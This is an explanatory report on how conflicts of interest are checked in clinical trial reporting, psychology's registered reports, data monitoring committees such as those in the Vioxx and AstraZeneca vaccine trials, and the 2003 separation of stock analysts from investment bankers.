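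A result missing from the registry may still appear in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017, many of them small. Only 46% had results in the registry, but 69% had a journal article. The public can therefore learn more about these trials than the registry shows, although authors have more freedom to choose what to report in an article.

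### Possible fines and actual ones

The FDA usually begins with a preliminary notice, which gives the sponsor 30 days before the agency reviews the trial again. It can then issue a formal notice of noncompliance and later seek a fine. One FDA letter quotes the statutory maximums as $10,000 for all violations in one proceeding, plus $10,000 a day if the sponsor has not corrected the violation within 30 days of a formal notice. The government adjusts these amounts for inflation. At that rate, a year of daily fines would come to $3.65 million, which would hurt a small company, but a large one might pay it to protect a successful drug.

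By spring 2026, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices but had imposed no fines, according to McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices and penalties still showed eight formal notices and no fines in July. The six response letters on the list are dated three and a half to ten months after the notices, well beyond the 30 days allowed. Yet according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA stated in guidance that it "generally intends to seek civil money penalties" from sponsors that ignore a formal notice.

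The FDA (2024) explained its limited enforcement when it answered a petition from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group. It wrote that it must prove each violation, that sponsors can demand a hearing and appeal twice, and that its staff have other work that does more for public health. Its software cannot reliably identify which trials the law covers, so employees have to check confidential files by hand.

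Some enforcement followed the March 2026 messages, though enforcement had begun earlier. Duchesnay, a Canadian company, entered results in June 2022 for a trial of its morning-sickness drug in pregnant adolescents, but did not complete the submission. The FDA's preliminary notice is dated March 17, 2026, almost four years later. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports that the agency sent letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex, in October. If both were formal notices, they bring the total to at least ten. There appears to be no public count of how many of the 2,200 recipients have posted their results since March. Marty Makary, the commissioner who launched the campaign, had left the agency by June, according to Foley's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement*.

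### Whether checking matters more than the rule

Sponsors often submit missing results quickly once the FDA contacts them. Ramachandran and colleagues obtained the 58 preliminary notices that the agency sent between 2013 and April 2021, of which 57 concerned missing results. Sponsors took a median of 22 days to submit the results after a notice, RAPS reported. The law already applied to these sponsors, so the notices probably prompted the submissions. The evidence is limited because the FDA chose whom to contact and nobody tracked a similar group that received no notice. The FDA also closed some cases without results, for example when the company no longer existed.

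The notices contain both a reminder and the threat of a fine, so it is less clear which one sponsors were responding to. Makary said companies were "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results," which would call for penalties. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers in this field, disagree in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. In their experience, most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who is responsible. Two other lawyers told Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, that researchers may not know about the requirement.

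The Duchesnay case fits the lawyers' account fairly well, because a company that has already entered its results is not obviously hiding them. The median response time of 22 days also suggests that many sponsors had their results at hand. But a sponsor hiding bad results might release them just as fast once caught, so a fast response doesn't show whether the lawyers are right.

The written rule probably has some effect by itself. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' completed trials had no results on the US registry more than a year after completion. US law covered only four of the 1,468 trials without results, and neither UK nor EU law required the universities to post results for the others there. The share without results is far higher than among trials that US law covers, but the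 comparison is rough because universities report less than companies do and some may have posted results on a European registry.

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which has applied since January 2022, requires a summary of results within a year of a trial's end and leaves penalties to the member states. The UK introduced a similar requirement in April 2026, too recently for anyone to measure its effect.

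Goldacre argued for routine audits and individual accountability in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015). The US record supports audits more than fines, which the FDA has never tried. The campaign group's petition asked the FDA to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year. The FDA agreed to publish its notices and called them "very effective," but refused to commit to an annual number. It had sent 232 in about 13 years, so a sponsor with overdue results could reasonably expect never to receive one.

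## Registered reports in psychology

A sponsor can depart from a registered plan partly because journals choose articles after seeing the results, and few editors compare the article with the plan. With a registered report, the journal accepts the article based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the results. The format began in psychology and neuroscience, and most of the evidence about its effects comes from those fields.

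### Acceptance before the results

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes two stages of review. At stage 1, authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes before the study is run. If the plan is good enough, the journal grants in-principle acceptance, which commits it to publishing the article whether or not the data support the hypotheses. The authors then usually file the plan in a repository and run the study. At stage 2, reviewers check that the authors kept to the plan and that the data justify their conclusions. Reviewers cannot reopen the argument about the methods, and editors cannot reject the article because the results disappoint them. Authors may add unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

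Journals can still reject the finished article for other reasons. According to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, the journal *eLife* accepted 17 of 18 completed replications whose plans it had reviewed in advance, and rejected one.

In-principle acceptance gives authors less to gain from a positive result. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, describes success in psychology as publishing many papers in prestigious journals and securing grants. When journals prefer positive results, a psychologist who finds nothing has a reason to try another analysis, rewrite the hypothesis to fit the data or abandon the article. With in-principle acceptance, the psychologist gets the publication whatever the result, but risks losing it by departing from the plan. Editors may still prefer striking findings, but they have to choose studies before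 they know which ones will produce them.

Registered reports don't remove all of the reward for positive results. O’Mahony (2023) found in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* that articles with more supported hypotheses tended to be cited more, among both registered reports and standard articles. The format also takes longer. Allen and Mehler (2019) write in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond* that the extra work of open methods, mainly planning and review before data collection, can easily double the length of a project. That is a serious drawback for someone on a short contract. Yet PhD students and postdocs were the first authors of 77% of the 141 submissions that Chambers and Tzavella examined at four journals.

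Psychologists' stake in their results is mainly their careers. Careers bring salaries, but registered reports work because the reward comes through publication, which a journal can promise in advance. A journal cannot promise a drug company sales. If the company's drug failed in a registered report, the company would get its article but still lose the sales, so its financial stake in the result would be as large as before. The format could still help by giving the company less freedom to change its analysis and by letting reviewers object to a weak competitor drug before the trial began, which trial registration does not allow. How much this would help is unknown, because the comparisons that follow do not separate researchers with a financial stake from those without one.

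### A 52-point difference

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard articles.

The 96% is implausible in itself. Psychologists could reach it honestly only if they were right about nearly everything they test and ran studies large enough to detect nearly every effect. Scheel (2019), in *Positive result rates in psychology*, a conference abstract with an earlier count, points out that psychology studies are known for low statistical power, meaning that they often miss effects that exist. The figure is high partly because partial support counted as positive, but the same rule applied to the registered reports.

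It is harder to say how much of the 52-point difference the format caused. Many registered reports are replications, which repeat an earlier study to see if its result holds up, and these might fail more often than original research. In Scheel's earlier count, 42 of 68 registered reports contained a replication, but none of the standard articles did. Two sets of figures separate the two kinds of study:

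| Hypotheses supported in registered reports | Replications | Original studies |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel: first hypothesis in each of 68 psychology reports | 36% | 54% |
| Allen and Mehler: all hypotheses in 113 psychology and biomedical reports | 34% | 45.5% |

Replications produced positive results somewhat less often in both, although Scheel's difference was not statistically significant. According to O'Mahony, excluding replications from the published 2021 sample raises its share of positive results to only 50%, so replications account for about six points of the 52-point gap.

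### Riskier hypotheses or more careful authors

Chambers and Tzavella raise two other possibilities. Authors may use the format to test hypotheses that are unlikely to be true, because they know the journal will publish the paper whatever the result. Or the format may attract people who would have reported their results honestly in any article.

To account for some of the differences between the two groups, O’Mahony matched each registered report with two standard articles from the same journal and period, on as similar a topic as possible. She counted every hypothesis, not just the first, because researchers writing a standard article may lead with whichever one worked. Among articles with identifiable hypotheses, the average share of hypotheses with full or partial support was 46% in the 140 registered reports and 78% in the 241 standard articles. A journal's general policies cannot easily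 explain that difference, since both kinds of article came from the same journals. However, the difference is smaller than the 2021 one, and O’Mahony knew which format she was coding. Two articles on the same topic may also test hypotheses of very different plausibility.

Experiments on psychic powers offer a better check on the long-shot explanation. In 1976, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* began encouraging researchers to submit their designs for review before collecting data, and it published the resulting articles alongside ordinary ones until about 1993. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, compared the two kinds of article. Two of the three researchers coded the experiments without knowing which had been reviewed in advance. Of the 131 hypothesis tests in the articles reviewed in advance, 11 (8.4%) were statistically significant, compared with 66 of 232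 (28.4%) in the others. Neither the type of psychic power nor the date of publication explained the difference.

Psychic powers probably do not exist. If they don't, all of these hypotheses were long shots, and about 5% of the tests should have reached significance by chance. The 95% confidence interval includes that figure for the articles reviewed in advance (4.0% to 16.8%) but not for the ordinary articles (21.5% to 36.4%). Riskier hypotheses therefore seem a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups. More careful experimenters may still have chosen advance review, and the sample was only 60 articles from one unusual journal with looser procedures than today's.

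Some of the favorable evidence also comes from people with ties to the format. Chambers, who proposed it at the journal *Cortex* in 2012, works at Cardiff University, where Allen worked and O'Mahony wrote her thesis. The 2021 comparison and the parapsychology study lack that connection, and their results are also favorable.

None of these comparisons can separate selective publication from p-hacking, because registered reports restrict both. A variant called results-blind review could help, because reviewers judge a finished study without seeing its results. This stops journals from selecting papers by their results, though authors can still p-hack. Ordinary preregistration does roughly the opposite, restricting p-hacking but not selection by journals, and researchers have measured its effects more thoroughly.

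### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Psychologists who preregister a study post their hypotheses and plan before collecting data, much as drug sponsors do, but no journal has agreed to publish the results. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) took 193 such studies that had earned a journal's preregistration badge or a prize for publishing preregistered work. They excluded registered reports and matched each study with an unregistered one from the same year that cited much of the same literature.

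The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. Effects were slightly, but not significantly, smaller in the preregistered studies. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. They also justified the sample size with a power calculation more often (55% against 23%). Adjusting for sample size made no difference to the comparison of positive results. Without that adjustment, the larger samples could have hidden a reduction in false positives, because they detect real effects more often.

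The result does not rule out a modest benefit, because the 99% confidence interval allows a true share of about 55% with preregistration, against 68% without it. The researchers also had to count results differently in the two groups. They counted the planned hypotheses in preregistered studies, but in the others they counted nearly every result not labeled as exploratory or as a check. Authors may succeed less often with side results than with their main hypotheses, so this method could have made the unregistered studies look better than they were.

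Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) did find a difference, with positive results in 64% of preregistered studies and 79% of unregistered ones. The median effect in the preregistered studies was also less than half as large (a correlation of 0.16 against 0.36). But the preregistered group included registered reports, and they drew the unregistered studies at random from across psychology without matching them by topic. The lower share of positive results could therefore come partly from the registered reports or from differences between subfields. The matched comparison is more informative about ordinary preregistration, despite its counting problem.

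Vague plans are one likely reason for the weak effect. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. Preregistration by itself made no meaningful difference to their distribution. Many economists had registered a trial without an analysis plan, or with one too vague to restrict them much. Brodeur and colleagues found significantly less p-hacking in trials with a complete plan. Economists who write complete plans may be more careful in other ways, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

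*Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* (2026), itself a registered report, cites earlier findings that structured preregistration templates restrict researchers more than free-form ones do. But even when a study has a detailed plan, the journal can still reject a null result. If journals publish mostly the preregistered studies that succeeded, the published share of positive results can stay high without p-hacking. Registered reports address both loose plans and selective publication, which may be why their results differ so much more from those of standard articles.

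### Quality and departures from the plan

A low share of positive results could mean that the studies were bad at detecting effects. Soderberg and colleagues addressed this by asking 353 researchers to rate 29 registered reports and 57 standard articles on similar topics, according to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*. Half of the pairs shared a lead author or a journal. The researchers judged some qualities before they saw the results and others afterwards. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and overall quality, and about the same for novelty and creativity. Chambers and Tzavella add that this held even among researchers who were neutral or skeptical about the format.

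Registered reports also did better when other researchers tried to reproduce the published numbers from the original data. Attempts succeeded for 57% of 35 psychology reports with open data and code, compared with 31% of standard articles in an earlier study.

Registered reports limit departures from the plan more strictly than ordinary preregistration does. Authors may make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval (*Practical routes to preregistration*, 2025). Someone therefore has a duty to compare the article with the plan, a duty that COMPare's researchers had found missing at leading medical journals.

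Without that duty, researchers leave many changes unmentioned. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (2024) found that only four preregistered articles, 28% of the sample, had either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. The share was 18% in an earlier sample from the journal *Psychological Science*. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco et al., 2025) found that authors had not disclosed most of their deviations.

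The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy reexamining registered reports* describes Clayson's similar check of brain-recording research. On average, the criteria in the articles matched 60% of what the researchers had registered. Clayson concluded that preregistration, including registered reports, is "not the panacea we were hoping it would be." He suspects the mismatches come more from lack of time than from dishonesty, since busy researchers may not bother to report small changes they think don't affect the results.

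Some departures from a preregistered plan improve a study. *The Uptake of Preregistration* (2026), a review of sports science, was originally going to have 10% of its articles double-checked. Two coders agreed on 96% of that sample, but a 4% disagreement rate across 2,006 articles could have meant dozens of errors, so the researchers double-checked them all and reported the change. A rule forbidding all departures would have made the review worse, while a duty to disclose them required only a few sentences.

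## Independent data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Registration and registered reports require researchers to make decisions before anyone has seen the results, but some decisions can't be made in advance. If patients on a new drug start having heart attacks halfway through a trial, someone has to decide whether the trial should go on, and the sponsor has a financial stake in that decision. A data monitoring committee is a group outside the trial team that sees the interim results by treatment group and advises the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial.

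Advisers to the US National Institutes of Health proposed independent data monitoring committees in 1967 because they doubted that people closely involved in a trial could judge its early results objectively. Drug companies began to use them widely only in the 1990s. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot give consent, but in its draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the Food and Drug Administration strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious harm.

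### Who appoints the committee and what it sees

The sponsor usually chooses the members of a data monitoring committee, gives them their instructions and pays them. For this reason, in guidance from 2006 that is still in effect, the FDA treated independence as a matter of degree and acknowledged that these committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor. In some trials a steering committee appoints the members, but it typically includes people from the sponsor too. Data monitoring committees consist mostly of physicians, with at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist.

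Companies often also agree to cover the legal costs of committee members who are sued over the trial. Ellenberg, a biostatistician, points out in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity* (2012) that this can leave a member's defense to lawyers whose first duty is to the company.

The committee's independence depends partly on who can see the results. Its meetings normally have an open session, where company staff can discuss recruitment, dropouts and other practical matters, and a closed session, where the members compare the treatment groups. Ideally, the only other person in the closed session is the statistician who prepared the figures. The FDA prefers that this statistician come from outside the company and have no part in running the trial.

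Withholding the interim comparison of treatment groups from the sponsor also protects the trial. A sponsor that knew which outcome was going well could make it the primary outcome and update the registry entry so that the choice looked planned. Without that knowledge, the sponsor can still change its plans in response to outside news, such as another trial's results, without raising that suspicion.

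A written charter sets out how often the committee will meet, who may attend, which data it will see, how it will check members for conflicts and what it may recommend. The FDA wants all members to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and preferably before the first patient enrolls. The committee can recommend stopping the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision. If the committee warns of a safety problem, the sponsor must investigate whether the law requires it to report the finding to the FDA.

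### Why committees set stopping rules in advance

Checking a trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false positive, even when everyone is honest. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a committee checks the results five times at equal intervals, ready to stop as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. The chance of a false positive is about 14%, nearly three times the intended 5%. Five separate trials would have a higher chance of at least one false positive, 23% (1 − 0.95⁵), because they wouldn't share patients as the five checks do. About half of the false positives in the repeatedly checked trial would favor the drug.

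Statisticians correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. The best-known method, which O'Brien and Fleming published in 1979, is strictest at the beginning. For five equally spaced looks, it allows the trial to stop at look *k* only if the z-score exceeds

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

At the first look this gives 4.56, and by the last it has fallen to 2.04, close to the usual 1.96. In terms of p-values:

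| Look | Chance of a false positive so far, testing at 0.05 each time | P-value needed under O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.008 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.041 |

The chance of a false positive over all five looks is then 5%. The early thresholds are strict because results from the first few patients vary widely, so an ineffective drug can easily look good. This strictness lets the final threshold stay close to the usual 0.05, at 0.041. Pocock's older method uses the same threshold of about 0.016 at every look, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end.

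A company benefits greatly if its trial stops early for benefit, because it can apply sooner to sell the drug. A stopping boundary fixed in advance makes it harder for a committee that favors the company to recommend an early stop. But committees treat boundaries as guidelines, and may reasonably ask for a trial to continue if the drug crosses the boundary for benefit while a safety problem is emerging.

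Committees have even more discretion when deciding whether to stop a trial for harm. They usually require less proof than they would to stop it for benefit, and they compare the groups on many side effects, some of them unanticipated, so a charter cannot set a stopping boundary for each one. A member's financial stake can therefore influence the decision most when the committee is judging whether an unexpected difference between the groups is a real danger or due to chance.

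### Heart attacks in Merck's Vioxx trial

The committee for Merck's VIGOR trial faced a decision of this kind in 1999. Merck wanted to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused less stomach damage than an older drug, naproxen, and tested the two on 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx did cause less stomach damage, but the published article reported heart attacks in 0.4% of patients taking it and 0.1% of those taking naproxen (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*).

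The VIGOR trial's monitoring committee saw the gap in cardiovascular problems widen during the trial. National Public Radio (NPR) investigated the committee's work in 2006, and a blog post from that month, *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest and the Decision to Continue the VIGOR* (2006), quotes the findings at length. When the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt became the committee's chair, he and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock. A Merck employee attended all of the committee's meetings, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. Another member told NPR that he had not given talks for Merck while on the committee. After NPR found documents showing that he had consulted for the company, he checked his records and found that he had given talks for it in the summer of 1999.

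At its last meeting, in December 1999, the committee decided that the heart problems did not justify stopping the trial but did need analysis. Merck wanted to wait. When Weinblatt insisted, Merck proposed counting only the problems reported to it by a date one month before the trial ended, and he agreed. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the trial's investigators, instead told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the committee itself chose the date. In either case, the date was chosen after the committee had seen the results, which was too late for it to serve as a safeguard.

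The cut-off excluded three of the 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients. Each group had about 4,000 patients, so including those three would have raised the rate from roughly 0.4% to 0.5%. The published figures were too low, but they still showed a large difference. Berman puts more blame on the article's wording. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which made a fourfold or fivefold danger look like a benefit of naproxen.

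Soon after agreeing to the cut-off, Weinblatt signed a contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, or $60,000 in all. Some patients were still taking their assigned drugs at the time. He told NPR that the committee had already completed its task and that he had used his independent judgment throughout.

It is hard to say whether a committee without these ties would have stopped the trial. The members told NPR they could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both. Several outside experts thought in retrospect that the committee should have stopped the trial anyway, and one of them, Curt Furberg, pointed out that there was little evidence that naproxen prevented heart attacks. But the trial had no placebo group that could have settled the question.

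A later trial tested whether Vioxx prevented colon polyps, and its committee recommended stopping after cardiovascular problems rose significantly above the placebo rate. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, according to Nissen (2006), in *ADAPT*. The two committees gave different advice, but they also had different evidence, so we can't infer from the comparison how the chair's shares affected his judgment. The withdrawal does show that a committee's advice can lead a company to give up a very profitable drug.

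### AstraZeneca's outdated vaccine figures

AstraZeneca did not choose the committee for the US trial of its Covid-19 vaccine. The US government helped pay for the trial, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, had appointed one committee to oversee several companies' vaccine trials.

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective, meaning that symptomatic cases were 79% less common among vaccinated people than in the placebo group. The figure was based on 141 cases up to February 17. The same day, the trial's data monitoring committee wrote to the company and to government officials that these data were out of date and could mislead the public. Newer data put the figure between 69% and 74%, according to the *Washington Post*'s report on the letter. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases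 made the objection public within hours. On March 25, the company published a new figure of 76%, based on 190 cases.

AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February date in advance, which was a better defense than Merck could have offered for its own cut-off. But this did not address the committee's complaint that AstraZeneca had chosen the more favorable figures when more complete ones existed. The vaccine's efficacy was 74% in the final analysis, published that September.

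The correction was only three percentage points, less than the margin of error, and did not change the conclusion that the vaccine worked. It also came quickly, whereas COMPare's researchers had waited months for *The Lancet* to print their letters. Unlike them, the committee had already seen the data and could complain to a public agency willing to publish the complaint. In an ordinary commercial trial, the committee reports in confidence to the company.

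A public funder can put pressure on a committee too. Ellenberg says staff of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sat in on the monitoring of the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of trials that included hormone therapy. The staff refused to let the committee discuss its recommendations without them, and at times pressed it to recommend what they wanted. Outside experts who depend on the NIH for research money may be reluctant to resist. The institute later changed its policy to allow private sessions.

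### The FDA's 2006 guidance and its 2024 draft

When the VIGOR committee did its work, the FDA's only recommendations on data monitoring committees were in a broader 1998 document on trial statistics. The agency published dedicated guidance in March 2006 and proposed a stricter replacement in February 2024.

| | 2006 guidance | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing financial ties to the sponsor, apart from pay for committee work | Members should "generally" have none | Members should have none |
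| Ongoing financial ties to the sponsor's direct competitors | No explicit limit | Members should have none |
| Company staff in closed sessions | Discouraged, and the committee should be able to meet without them | Only the members and the statistician presenting the results |

The addition of competitors, which the law firm Hall Render also highlights, closes a gap because someone with shares in a rival company could profit if the trial failed, and would have a reason to interpret a harmless difference as dangerous.

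The FDA's page describes the draft as neither final nor in effect, and *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), from Advarra, a company that runs such committees, confirmed this on July 31, 2026. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, because FDA guidance does not bind companies. Both versions also concern *ongoing* relationships. They would discourage a chair from holding $73,000 of the sponsor's stock, but they might not cover a consulting contract signed just after the committee's last meeting, even though the hope of such a contract could influence a member as much as an existing one.

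Drug companies object mainly that too few people are qualified to serve. *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance on data monitoring committees* (Hayes, 2024) reports that PhRMA, their US trade association, asked the FDA for flexibility on conflicts for this reason. Samsung Bioepis, a Korean drugmaker, suggested that disclosure could partly address conflicts. The industry has an interest in looser rules, but independent experts share the concern. The biostatistician David DeMets, who had served on committees for 30 years, said in NPR's *Q&A* (2006) that there were not enough trained people to give every trial a committee, and that demanding absolute separation from sponsors might reduce committees' expertise.

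Some critics want a public body, rather than companies, to appoint committee members. Ellenberg doubts that one organization could find suitable experts for every industry trial. She suggests that companies could instead propose members and the FDA could reject those with conflicts, as it does for its own advisory committees. Reviewing them would take staff time, and the FDA already cites demands on staff time as a reason for its limited enforcement of the law on reporting results.

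### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a committee's independence on its decisions. The available evidence concerns related questions.

Decker and Ottaviani's study of p-values from ClinicalTrials.gov found no significant link between having a monitoring committee and p-hacking. This is weak evidence against committees, because their main job is to judge whether a trial should continue, and the sponsor usually analyzes and publishes the final results. The registry also records only whether a trial has a committee, so the comparison does not distinguish committees chaired by a shareholder from those with no financial ties.

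*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same questions but did not stop early. On average, the relative risk (the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it) in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials showed a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction in risk, the ones that stopped early would typically show about 0.57, a 43% reduction.

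The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 bad outcomes, and it appeared whether or not a trial had a formal stopping rule. A rule such as O'Brien-Fleming limits how often an ineffective drug appears to work, but it does not ensure an accurate estimate of an effective drug's benefit. A trial is more likely to cross the rule's stopping boundary when chance has made the drug look better than it is, and stopping then preserves the overestimate.

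The size of the bias is in dispute. Ellenberg cites critics who consider it small and easy to correct, and who question the ethics of withholding a proven treatment from patients to get a more precise estimate. The critics also find the gap unsurprising. Bassler and colleagues compared trials that had unusually good early results with trials that didn't, so some difference was inevitable even if the average of all the trials was correct. Their ratio therefore probably overstates the bias. It also doesn't measure the effect of conflicts of interest, since a wholly independent committee that followed its stopping boundary would produce the same kind of exaggeration.

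### Why the effect of independence is hard to measure

To measure the effect of independence, researchers would first need to know which committees were independent, and articles often leave this out. *A systematic review of the reporting of Data Monitoring Committees' roles* (Fernandes, van der Lee and Offringa, 2009) examined trials involving children in eight leading journals. Of 89 articles that mentioned a committee, only 33 reported on its independence from industry. Of 32 trials that stopped early, 22 reported no stopping guidelines set in advance. Some of those trials may have had guidelines without reporting them.

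Even with better reporting, simply comparing trials with more and less independent committees would mislead. Sponsors tend to appoint committees for long and dangerous trials, and they may take the most care over independence when they expect harm. Trials with the most independent committees could then stop for harm more often simply because their drugs were riskier. Most interim reviews also end with a recommendation to continue, so researchers would need very many trials to detect a difference in how often committees stop them. And if a drug later proves harmful, the decision to continue its trial was not necessarily a mistake, as the dispute over naproxen shows.

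An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Researchers could give the same interim results to experienced committee members, randomly tell some of them that they were working for the drug's maker, and compare their recommendations, much as psychologists did with forensic experts. The stakes would be artificial, but researchers would not need to know which recommendation was right. The FDA could also study real decisions, because it can request a committee's confidential minutes and the data behind each interim analysis once a trial is over. Reviewers with no stake, who did not know how the trial ended, could then judge the same evidence the committee saw.

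## Separating stock analysts from investment bankers after 2003

Conflicts of interest are easier to study among stock analysts than on data monitoring committees, because two committees rarely judge the same evidence. Several analysts usually rate the same company at the same time, and some of their employers earn fees from that company while others don't, so researchers can compare conflicted analysts with unconflicted ones. In 2003 and 2004, US authorities also imposed strict safeguards on 12 investment banks but not on their competitors, which gave researchers a comparison group.

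### How banking fees rewarded favorable ratings

Investment banks earn fees by selling companies' new shares and bonds to investors (underwriting) and by advising companies on mergers. Many also employ analysts, who study companies and tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell their shares. Investors want these ratings to be accurate, but a company wants its own rating to be favorable and can take its banking business elsewhere if it isn't.

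In the years around 2000, banks passed this pressure on to their analysts. *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists investigators' allegations that investment bankers assessed analysts' performance and influenced both their pay and which companies they covered. Part of that pay allegedly depended on how much the analysts had helped the banking side. Analysts also allegedly joined sales presentations at which bankers implicitly promised favorable research. Barber and colleagues, whose work GAO reviewed, found that buy recommendations at one point outnumbered sell recommendations by 35 to 1.

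Favorable ratings may not have won banks much business. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm (2003) studied 16,625 US share and bond offerings from December 1993 to June 2002 and found no evidence that aggressive recommendations improved a bank's chances of winning the underwriting. But analysts whose pay depended on pleasing bankers had a financial incentive to give high ratings whether or not those ratings won business.

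### What the banks agreed to

Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, began investigating Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget in 2001. In April 2003, ten large banks reached the Global Research Analyst Settlement with Spitzer, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and other regulators. Two more banks settled on much the same terms in 2004. The regulators alleged that three of the first ten (Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney) had published fraudulent research. The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

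The ten banks had to pay $1.39 billion, according to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003). This included $487.5 million in penalties, $387.5 million in repaid profits and $432.5 million for independent research. Salomon Smith Barney's share was $400 million. Its star analyst, Jack Grubman, agreed to pay $15 million, and Blodget agreed to pay $4 million. Both accepted a permanent ban from working for brokers, dealers or investment advisers.

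The Settlement also required the banks to give research and investment banking separate offices, managers, legal staff and budgets, according to an SEC fact sheet. The banks could no longer base an analyst's pay, even indirectly, on banking revenue, and had to base a significant part of it on the quality and accuracy of the research. Bankers could no longer help decide which companies analysts covered, and analysts could no longer help pitch for business. When analysts and bankers discussed the merits of a proposed deal, someone from the legal or compliance department had to be present.

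For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers research from at least three outside firms. An independent consultant had the final say over which research to buy, so a bank could not pick friendly suppliers. The requirement ended for most of the banks in July 2009.

Around the same time, the securities industry's own regulators introduced rules for all firms. NASD Rule 2711 and the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 472 took effect in July 2002, and the regulators strengthened them in 2003 and 2005. These rules had the same purpose as the Settlement. They were weaker in several respects, but stricter in a few:

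| | Settlement (12 banks) | Industry rules (all firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts' pay | No link to banking revenue, even an indirect one | No link to specific banking deals |
| Offices | Physically separate | No such requirement |
| Bankers checking draft reports for factual errors | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Bankers' influence over which companies analysts cover | Forbidden | No express limit |
| Retaliation against an analyst for an unfavorable report on a client | Not specifically covered | Forbidden |
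| Analysts' personal share trading | Not specifically covered | Restricted |

The 12 sanctioned banks had to follow both sets of requirements.

### Bias at sanctioned banks and at other banks

Stephannie Larocque, in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarizes the most informative test of these reforms, which she published in 2017 with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller. They examined recommendations from 1998 to 2009 and calculated for each one:

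relative recommendation = analyst's rating − median rating among all analysts covering the stock

On a scale from 1 ("strong sell") to 5 ("strong buy"), an analyst who gives a stock a 4 when the median is 3 scores +1. Affiliation bias is how much higher analysts score, on average, when their employer has a banking relationship with the company. Because the measure compares ratings of the same stock, general swings in optimism, such as those of the technology boom and crash, do not affect it. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at share underwriting, but Larocque and her coauthors also counted bond underwriting and advice on mergers.

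Researchers found strong affiliation bias before the Settlement, both at banks that regulators later sanctioned and at other banks. Afterwards, the bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81%, then kept shrinking until it had disappeared by the end of the period studied. It remained strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts still issued more favorable ratings and fewer unfavorable ones than unaffiliated analysts did.

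This is a difference-in-differences comparison. Both groups of banks went through the same stock market crash and came under the same industry rules, so the crash and the rules can't easily explain why only one group improved. The scandal is harder to rule out as an explanation because the sanctioned banks got the worst publicity. They were also among the largest banks, and might have reformed more than the others even without a settlement.

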